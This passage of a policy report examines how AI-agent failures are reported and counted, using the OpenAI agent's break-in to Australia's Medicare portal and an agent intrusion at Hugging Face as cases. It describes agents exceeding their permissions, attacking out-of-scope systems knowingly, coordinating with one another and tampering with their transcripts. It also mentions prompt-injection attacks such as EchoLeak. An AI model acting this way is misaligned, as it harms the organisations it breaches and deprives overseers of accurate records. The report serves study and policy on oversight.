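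- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: The agency's staff first see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: They confirm the weakness, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the event.

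Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September. OpenAI had taken 54 days to record the access and another 29 to send the email, and Albanese's office learned of it nine days after that.

### Was it a hack of Medicare?

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* is fair to call the agent's actions a hack, but "Medicare" exaggerates what the agent reached. According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. In the article, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles says that the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it some information, but that Medicare itself was not compromised and the impact was "relatively minor".

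Calling the incident a "hack" also invites comparisons with much larger thefts. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) includes a list of Australian data breaches, among them one at the insurer Medibank that compromised the personal data of about 9.7 million people. The portal incident was among the least harmful on that list. But no human attacker chose the target, and the comparison with Medibank doesn't help readers judge how likely an agent is to do this again.

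OpenAI's own first label erred in the opposite direction. Its email reported a "security vulnerability", which is a weakness in Services Australia's software, and the agency's staff treated it as one. They checked whether the weakness was real, repaired it and rated the impact "low". A briefing for the minister on 18 September stated that the event had no regulatory implications. When the minister's office asked the next day whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief replied that work so far had focused on the "cyber incident perspective".

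Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a similar explanation for the choice of recipient. He told a parliamentary hearing that staff saw "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. OpenAI did have more senior contacts, as Marles had met its chief executive about a week before the government was formally informed, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

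Different wording would probably have shortened the nine days between the email and the news reaching the prime minister's office. A message headed "our agent broke into your server" would have been hard to treat as a routine tip. But the email's wording can't explain most of the delay, because OpenAI had already taken 83 days to send it, at least 29 of them after its security team knew. The label may also have contributed to the delay after the security team knew, if staff thought a minor software flaw could wait, but this isn't clear from the published messages.

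Details also changed as officials passed the news on. The ministerial briefing said there was no evidence that "data were accessed, altered or deleted", although OpenAI's email had said that the agent read program files and created one of its own. Officials' accounts also did not mention the failed attempt at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In September, Marles called the agent's contact with that institute and two other bodies "entirely normal" because it had obtained only public information. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried to get non-public data from the institute, which makes it a near miss. The agent therefore went out of scope at one organization if only effects count, or two if attempts are included.

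### What a reporting law would have changed

If the access had qualified as a critical safety incident, New York's rules would have required a report by 15 August and California's by 27 August, counting from the latest date on which OpenAI's security team recorded it. The Australian government heard on 10 September. But the required reports would have gone to officials in New York and California. New York's office may pass a report to other government bodies, but neither state's reporting rule requires a developer to tell the organization whose systems its agent entered. Even if the access had qualified, OpenAI could therefore have met both deadlines without Services Australia finding out.

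Telling the victim would not have been enough to inform the public either, because a breached agency may be as reluctant to publicize the breach as the company whose agent broke in. Services Australia's security chief planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into what the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* calls an "AI-driven cyber incident". The recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out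 that this creates no duty and sets no start date. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported a stronger requirement, that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue.

If Australia adopts that wording, its law could be much broader than the other three, because behavior can be misaligned without harming anyone. The failed attempt at the health institute would probably count. Thousands of test runs might count too, unless the government adds an exception like California's. Head Topics expects companies that report in time to receive some protection from penalties, which would partly address Wei and Heim's worry about fines.

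OpenAI has already changed its voluntary practice. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors training in real time and notifies affected parties before it fully understands an event. It had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

### Where one incident ends and the next begins

Sidhu and colleagues ask how to count a recurring failure, when a single incident begins and ends, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people or deployments. Under the American laws, the answers can determine whether a developer has to report anything.

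The $1 billion threshold applies to damage "arising from a single incident". Suppose that one flaw leads copies of an agent to destroy $30 million of property at each of 40 companies. If this counts as one incident, the damage is $1.2 billion and the developer has to report it if the other conditions hold, but 40 separate incidents would each fall far below the threshold. A developer would prefer to count 40 incidents, and could argue that there were 40 different victims on 40 different days. A regulator could reply that the same flaw caused the damage each time.

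For penalties, however, a developer would prefer to count several runs as one incident. If ten runs each met the conditions of the deception clause and a large developer reported none of them, the maximum New York penalty would be $1 million if the runs counted as one incident. If they counted as ten, it would be $28 million ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the nine later ones), assuming that each missing report is a separate violation.

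New York allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more, which suggests that an incident can expand in scope after the first filing. The law doesn't specify when a new event requires a new report. The Hugging Face intrusion could be dated from the failed attempt of 8 May, from when agents reached the internet later that month, or from the attack in July, and each choice gives a different starting point for the 72 hours.

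Victim counts in the Australian case have the same problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) refers to breaches of several government websites, while Marles described one breach and three ordinary visits. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that at least five Australian government sites were accessed and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations overall. The figures mix access of any kind with unauthorized access, so they can't be added or compared. A count of notified organizations is useful for finding everyone who needs to check their systems, but it is a poor measure of how many separate failures an agent had.

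Regulators could avoid some of this by asking for the number of affected organizations, runs and unauthorized actions in each report, figures that AISI published for its own incident. The count of incidents would then matter less, but regulators would still need a rule for thresholds and penalties. New York's law leaves room for them to write one.

### Where evaluation findings go instead

Developers publish most evaluation results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests and risks. New York will require a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The developer must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and it can publish all of this in a system card.

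The developer must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. California has the same requirement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. These summaries are confidential.

New York's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to outsiders, and lending it to an evaluator doesn't count. A company can therefore avoid public reporting entirely for a model it keeps internal. The main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion and the one that entered the Australian portal were both unreleased. Neither would have needed a system card, and any test results about them would have gone only to the state.

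Incident reports and safety evaluations also record different facts. New York's form for a critical safety incident will have fields for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The form need not cover how many other runs there were, how many attempts the environment blocked or whether the task was feasible. A system card may include some of this information, but a developer doesn't have to identify which test produced a reported incident. An analyst with both documents could therefore count the same run twice.

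The public will usually have only the evaluation, because California and New York keep incident reports confidential. Both states plan to publish anonymized, aggregated information from the reports each year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Like the totals from incident databases, this information need not include the number of runs, so readers may be unable to calculate a failure rate from it.

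For now, system cards also serve as informal incident reports. Most of the cases in METR's list came from Anthropic's documents, which probably reflects the company's willingness to publish as well as its models' behavior. A developer that leaves such events out of its system cards will look safer in any list compiled from those cards.

Some events don't have to be reported through either channel. If one run in the invented database test had reached the real company's records, injuring nobody and doing little damage, it would not have been a critical safety incident for those reasons. The system card would not have had to mention it either, since New York requires only summaries about catastrophic risk. The company that lost its order records might be the only outsider to know about the event, and it might not know that the intruder was an agent taking a test.

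## Proposals for common reporting standards

The laws leave out many agent failures and require few details about the ones they cover, so several groups have proposed fuller records. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also warned in July that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026).

Wei and Heim list seven choices designers of a reporting system must make, including what the system is for, who files and receives reports, whether events that did no harm count, and whether reporters stay anonymous. The proposals differ on these choices, mostly because some groups want to count and compare harms while others want to find their causes.

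### Forms that describe harm

In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues compare it with the European Commission's templates and with a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The OECD's criteria focus on how people were using the system and whom it harmed. A reporter describes how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted, then states whether the system caused the harm directly or only contributed to it. More specific options include human error, deliberate misuse and overreliance on the system. The reporter can also name the groups harmed, such as children, businesses or trade unions.

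The Commission asks for less in the initial report, where a company identifies the exact product and version, what went wrong and the likely cause, and can leave the root cause for a final report. CSET would collect more technical documents and details, such as whether the harm is repairable, and would require companies to report near misses.

The OECD intends its framework as an international benchmark, so each body that adopts it would presumably decide who must file a report and who may read it. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that two standards organizations, ETSI and ISO, are considering building on the framework. It also warns that the framework lacks information that security specialists need, which could stop them from adopting it.

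For the hypothetical database failure, the company could use the OECD's criteria to record the lost orders, the agent's autonomy and the human error of leaving a production login in the agent's workspace. But nothing in Sidhu and colleagues' comparison covers whether the agent could have finished the job on the test database, or how often the production database had rejected its requests.

Sidhu and colleagues propose their own reporting template. The reporter marks dates and quantities as known, estimated or unknown, and links later reports to the first one through a shared number. Causes must go in a separate field from the description of what the system did. With this template, Hugging Face's staff could have entered the intruder's logged actions as behavior in July and their guess about who was responsible as a suspected cause, then corrected the guess a few days later without changing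 the rest of the report.

The template is less suited to handling ambiguity. It defines the start date as when the incident "first occurred", but the Hugging Face intrusion has several possible starting points, all with well-documented dates. A reporter could mark any of these dates "known", and a reader still wouldn't know which event the reporter had counted as the start.

### Logs and the causes they reveal

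Ezell and colleagues start from the causes. They divide them into three groups, following methods that accident investigators use in fields such as aviation:

- System factors come from the agent's development and standing design, such as its training data, its system prompt or the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, including unclear instructions, a limit on time or tokens, excessive access to tools, or a web page with planted instructions.
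- Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent noticed information, understood it, chose what to do or carried out its choice. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that agents think like humans.

One incident can have causes of all three kinds. In the database case, training that rewarded persistence would be a system factor, and the exposed login would be a contextual factor. If the agent misread the ban on using production as a preference, that would be an error of understanding. The company can remove the login in an afternoon, but only the developer can change the training.

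The categories also separate cases that look alike from outside. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it wrongly assumed the company had agreed to take part, which is an error of understanding. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew it was out of scope and carried on, so their error was in choosing which goal to put first. Evidence for this distinction comes largely from chains of thought, which Ezell and colleagues caution don't always match the reasoning that produced an action.

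An investigator could also misuse the categories to blame an agent for being careful. Ezell and colleagues' list of errors includes failure to act. An agent that stopped safely on an infeasible task would seem to fit that description to an investigator who didn't know the task was infeasible.

Ezell and colleagues separate what goes in a report from what a company keeps for investigators. The report would give the exact model and version, describe the agent's tools and include logs with sensitive parts removed. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs, the actions the agent attempted with each tool, any errors, and a record of how the agent gained access. The company would therefore have records of blocked attempts, but probably only investigators would see them.

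Incident reports would also have to arrive before the relevant logs are deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. OpenAI took 54 days to record its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal, so under a 30-day limit those logs would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could do more damage, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

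They use EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, to show why investigators need such logs. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. Without the logs and Copilot's reasoning, outsiders can't tell which failure Microsoft needed to fix, or whether it did.

### What the agent was meant to do and what it did

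Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues consulted 23 experts from universities and industry for *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which lists 17 elements that a report should contain when somebody compromises an AI agent. Several come in pairs, so a reporter would record the autonomy the designers allowed and the autonomy the agent exercised, the tools it could use and the ones it used, and the planned and actual arrangement of agents.

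At Hugging Face, the last pair would have been the most revealing. The agents were meant to work alone, but many ended up on a shared message board. A report that described only the planned design would have left out one of the main causes.

Pustozerova and colleagues would also record whose identity an agent used for each action and who delegated the job to it. In the database case, this would show whether the agent had connected through its own account or with an employee's login. If the agent's own account had been given access to production, the company would need to change that account's permissions. If the agent had used an employee's login, the company would also need to find out why the agent acted as if it was allowed to use it.

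The scheme covers security incidents, which involve an attacker, so it excludes the Replit deletion. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that the parts describing the agent could also be used for cases like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which agents exceeded their limits without an attacker. But the scheme has no element for the agent's budget or for whether its task was feasible.

How much detail readers could see would depend on their purpose, with a court or someone trying to reproduce the incident seeing more than the public. Public reports would use broad categories instead of free text, so that several incidents match each combination of categories and no report reveals which company was involved. This would hide the rarest incidents the most, and those may be the ones other developers most need to hear about.

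### Confidential sharing

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a plan for companies to report incidents to one another in confidence. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, among others, published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) says that under the draft, members would report any case in which an AI system enters someone else's system without authorization, as well as breaches of confidential information and certain near misses.

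Members would preserve the agent's prompts, steps, tool calls, permissions and credentials, which cover some of the nine categories of evidence that TinyFish (2026) lists. Governments could observe the exchange but not control it.

An unauthorized entry counts even if it causes no harm. The agent's beliefs do not matter either, since the draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Claude Mythos 5's conviction that it was inside a simulation would therefore not have affected whether the event was reportable.

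Members would have to notify the affected organization as soon as possible, which neither California nor New York requires. They would send SAFE an initial report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare portal intrusion by 12 August. If OpenAI had been a member and the four-day period had started then, it would have had to send its first report by 18 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

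A company that reports to SAFE takes a legal risk, because the draft offers no protection from penalties or lawsuits. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback". Security firms already share information about threats, but they mostly describe what attackers did to them, whereas SAFE's members would often be describing what their own agents did to somebody else.

Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder. The aviation system gives reporters more protection, because NASA removes their names and the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. TinyFish points out that SAFE's reports would go to the alliance itself instead of an independent body like NASA. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance that no single vendor controls,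 but companies that build and sell AI would still be among those reading the reports.

The aviation waiver excludes deliberate violations, and that exclusion would be ambiguous if applied to AI agents. When an agent writes that a target is out of scope and attacks it anyway, its developer may not have intended the attack. A waiver for AI companies would have to specify whose intentions make a violation deliberate.

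SAFE could also publish reusable tests based on the incidents it receives. An evaluator could then run a test built from a real failure without seeing the confidential report behind it.

### Independent investigations

METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the developers' own investigations. It proposed this soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. A METR report published in May had already documented 44 incidents at four large developers.

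Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards running. They would also ask whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behavior. The question about safeguards matters in the Hugging Face case because the monitors that OpenAI says would have alerted its staff in time were not running during the evaluations, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

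To answer such questions, researchers would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and permission to run the models themselves. They could also search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove part of that data, retrain the model and see whether the behavior changed. METR admits that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

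Permission to run the models is probably the most valuable kind of access for anyone comparing incidents with evaluations. An investigator can rerun an incident with a feasible task, a shorter budget or a clear way to stop, and measure how often the agent still misbehaves. METR's investigators did not get this permission for the main model at OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their *Brief independent investigation* argued that if companies won't voluntarily grant the access that US transport accident investigators have, lawmakers should consider requiring it for incidents above a certain severity.

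### What each proposal would preserve

In the table, "yes" means that a proposal names the item. "Indirect" means that an investigator could probably work it out from the logs or access that companies would provide. The OECD row is based on Sidhu and colleagues' comparison, and the SAFE and METR rows are based on the accounts in Axios and The Decoder.

| | Feasibility | Stopping | Blocked attempts | Budget | Permissions | Log of every step | Dates |
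|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Sidhu and colleagues' template | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Ezell and colleagues | Indirect | Indirect | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pustozerova and colleagues | No | Indirect | Indirect | No | Yes | Yes | Indirect |
| SAFE draft | No | Indirect | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Indirect |
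| METR's investigations | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Yes | Indirect |
| Bouke's minimum lists | Incidents only | Both | Evaluations only | Evaluations only | Partly | Evaluations only | Incidents only |
| **Example: Hugging Face intrusion** | Estimates | Examples, no rate | No count | Mostly unknown | Known | Seen by investigators | Known, but start disputed |

Only Bouke lists feasibility and safe stopping. The other groups mostly set out to explain harmful events, which an agent that stops in time doesn't cause. None of them lists the number of similar runs in which nothing went wrong. METR comes closest, because a search of the training data could show how often the same behavior occurred there.

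The Hugging Face row is unusually full because few incidents lead to a long technical report and an outside investigation. It still has no count of blocked attempts and little about budgets. A row for the Replit deletion would contain almost nothing beyond the date, the customer's instructions and the agent's access to production.

### One shared vocabulary

If everyone used the same terms, the people closest to the evidence would classify each failure. The engineers who investigated the database failure know whether the agent had permission to use production and whether it made one attempt or several, while an outsider who classifies their report a year later has to guess. Shared terms would also stop a company from calling an incident a "security vulnerability" when its victim would call it a break-in.

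Sidhu and colleagues believe that governments will eventually have to reconcile their definitions of an incident, because a definition determines who must report. They don't think classifications will have to be reconciled, because a list of harms and a list of causes can both be useful for the same event. The AI Incident Database already hosts several classifications, although nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

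A single detailed classification would also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification based on the AI methods used before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most current incidents would fall under "other". Words such as "attempt" and "effect" should stay useful longer, because they describe what happened in a run rather than the technology.

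The burden on reporters is another reason to keep the common part short. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which of their 17 elements should be mandatory, and they worry that too much paperwork could itself cause failures. Sidhu and colleagues would at first ask reporters only for what they can reasonably know. Software could do some of the reporting work. MIT AI Risk's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents a working demonstration of FLARE-AI, an open-source system meant to help researchers get the right information to the right people.

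A common form can also make poor evidence look precise. Of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, six had infeasible tasks, and the reports on another nine didn't make clear whether the task was feasible. If a form offered only "feasible" and "infeasible", and reporters chose "feasible" whenever they were unsure, the published share of infeasible tasks would be 27% (6 of 22). The true share could be anywhere from 27% to 68% (15 of 22). An "unknown" option would preserve that range, but only if analysts reported the unknown cases instead of dropping them.

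### Separate vocabularies and a crosswalk

A crosswalk, a table that translates between classification schemes, lets prosecutors, security teams and benchmark designers keep the terms that suit their work. They have good reasons to classify the same event differently, and correcting the table is easier than correcting many completed forms.

Computer security offers a precedent. It gives individual weaknesses CVE numbers, such as EchoLeak's CVE-2025-32711, and classifies kinds of software weakness in a separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Specialists can therefore reclassify EchoLeak without changing its number. When Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database publicly disagreed about its severity, readers could still tell that both ratings referred to the same weakness.

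Agent failures would benefit from permanent numbers like the CVE numbers given to software vulnerabilities. If a developer's incident report and system card both gave the number of the run they described, readers would know not to count it twice. But attackers may exploit one vulnerability thousands of times or never, so each event would need its own number. Some failures also have no single vulnerability to number. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an agent's components can each work as intended and still cause an incident in combination.

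Part of a crosswalk for the benchmarks and definitions covered so far might look like this:

| Original term | Closest common term | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: successful attack | Out-of-scope attempt | No control had a chance to block it |
| Ying and colleagues: loss of control | Out-of-scope effect | The agent may have been unable to see its limits |
| Boundary-Bench: blocked action | Blocked out-of-scope attempt | Nobody had told the agent about the restriction |
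| ImpossibleBench: pass | Reward hacking | The task was infeasible |
| OECD: incident | Realized harm | The agent may have stayed within its permissions |

The last column is the most important because the first two alone make these terms seem more alike than they are.

Translating directly between every pair of the 40 benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues compared would take 780 crosswalks (40 × 39 / 2), but mapping each benchmark to a common set of terms would take only 40. Even crosswalks therefore need a small shared vocabulary at this scale. Going through common terms also adds errors, because it takes two translations instead of one. If each translation were right 90% of the time and the mistakes were independent, both would be right only 81% of the time.

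A crosswalk also cannot supply facts that nobody recorded. For example, translating an ExploitGym score will not show whether the agent attacked Hugging Face during the evaluation.

### Raw logs that anyone can relabel

Publishing the logs would let researchers classify failures without first agreeing on definitions. They could apply today's definitions and check each other's classifications, and others could apply better definitions in ten years. METR's estimate of how many agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts depended heavily on how it worded the criteria. With the transcripts, anyone could see which agents' classification changed with the wording and choose a definition that suited their own question.

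Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. Logs contain users' messages, company secrets and sometimes working credentials. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens among their 17 elements. Removing names may not be enough, since researchers have repeatedly identified people from supposedly anonymous data. Pustozerova and colleagues also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, where fears of exposing trade secrets contributed to under-reporting.

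Aviation shows that reports can be both mandatory and confidential. European rules require people to report certain events. They also require identifying details to be removed from the reports, and they protect reporters from punishment for honest mistakes. For agents, a workable system would probably let approved investigators see the full logs while the public saw counts and short excerpts. This would only partly achieve the original idea of letting everyone relabel the logs.

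Attackers would also target reporting systems. A company might provoke an incident at a competitor to force the competitor to disclose something valuable. It might also file fake reports and compare them with published totals to learn about a real report. If an AI agent reads the reports, an attacker could plant instructions for it in a log. Pustozerova and colleagues describe most of these as open problems, and each becomes more serious as reports get longer.

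The agents may tamper with the evidence, as some of OpenAI's did. Software that the agents can't alter would have to keep the logs, and investigators would need a way to detect changes to them.

Even an accurate log needs interpretation. It may show where an agent clicked on a web page, but not that the click landed on a button marked "approve". It may also omit whether the task was feasible or what permissions the operator gave in a meeting. Some failures may leave nothing alarming in the log. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

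### One failure and one test in the same terms

The three approaches work better together. A few shared terms can describe what happened in a run, each field can keep its own vocabulary for causes and harms, and investigators can check both against the logs.

Suppose the company in the invented database case had kept its logs and agreed on such terms with the testers. It gave its agent 10,000 jobs that month. The logs show 40 jobs in which the agent could not get something working on test data and so had a reason to try production. It tried production in ten of them. The database blocked nine of the attempts, and the tenth overwrote the 3,000 orders.

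| | Company | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs or runs | 10,000 | 200 |
| Agent had a reason to use production | 40 | 200 |
| Agent tried to reach production | 10 | 50 |
| Attempt took effect | 1 | 14 |
| Attempts, as a share of runs with a reason | 25% | 25% |
| Boundary yield | 10% | 28% |

The company had one incident in 10,000 jobs and the evaluation found a violation rate of 7%, so the figures seemed to be about two different agents. Once both results were expressed in the same terms, the agent was equally likely in both settings to try to leave its scope when it had a reason to. The company had far fewer incidents mainly because its jobs seldom gave the agent a reason.

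The match is less exact than it looks. With only 40 jobs, the company's 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 41%, and it depends on someone's judgment of which jobs gave the agent a reason. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true yield from under 1% to about 45%, so the company can't yet conclude that its controls are better than the ones in the test. It would have to keep counting refused connections for several more months to find out.
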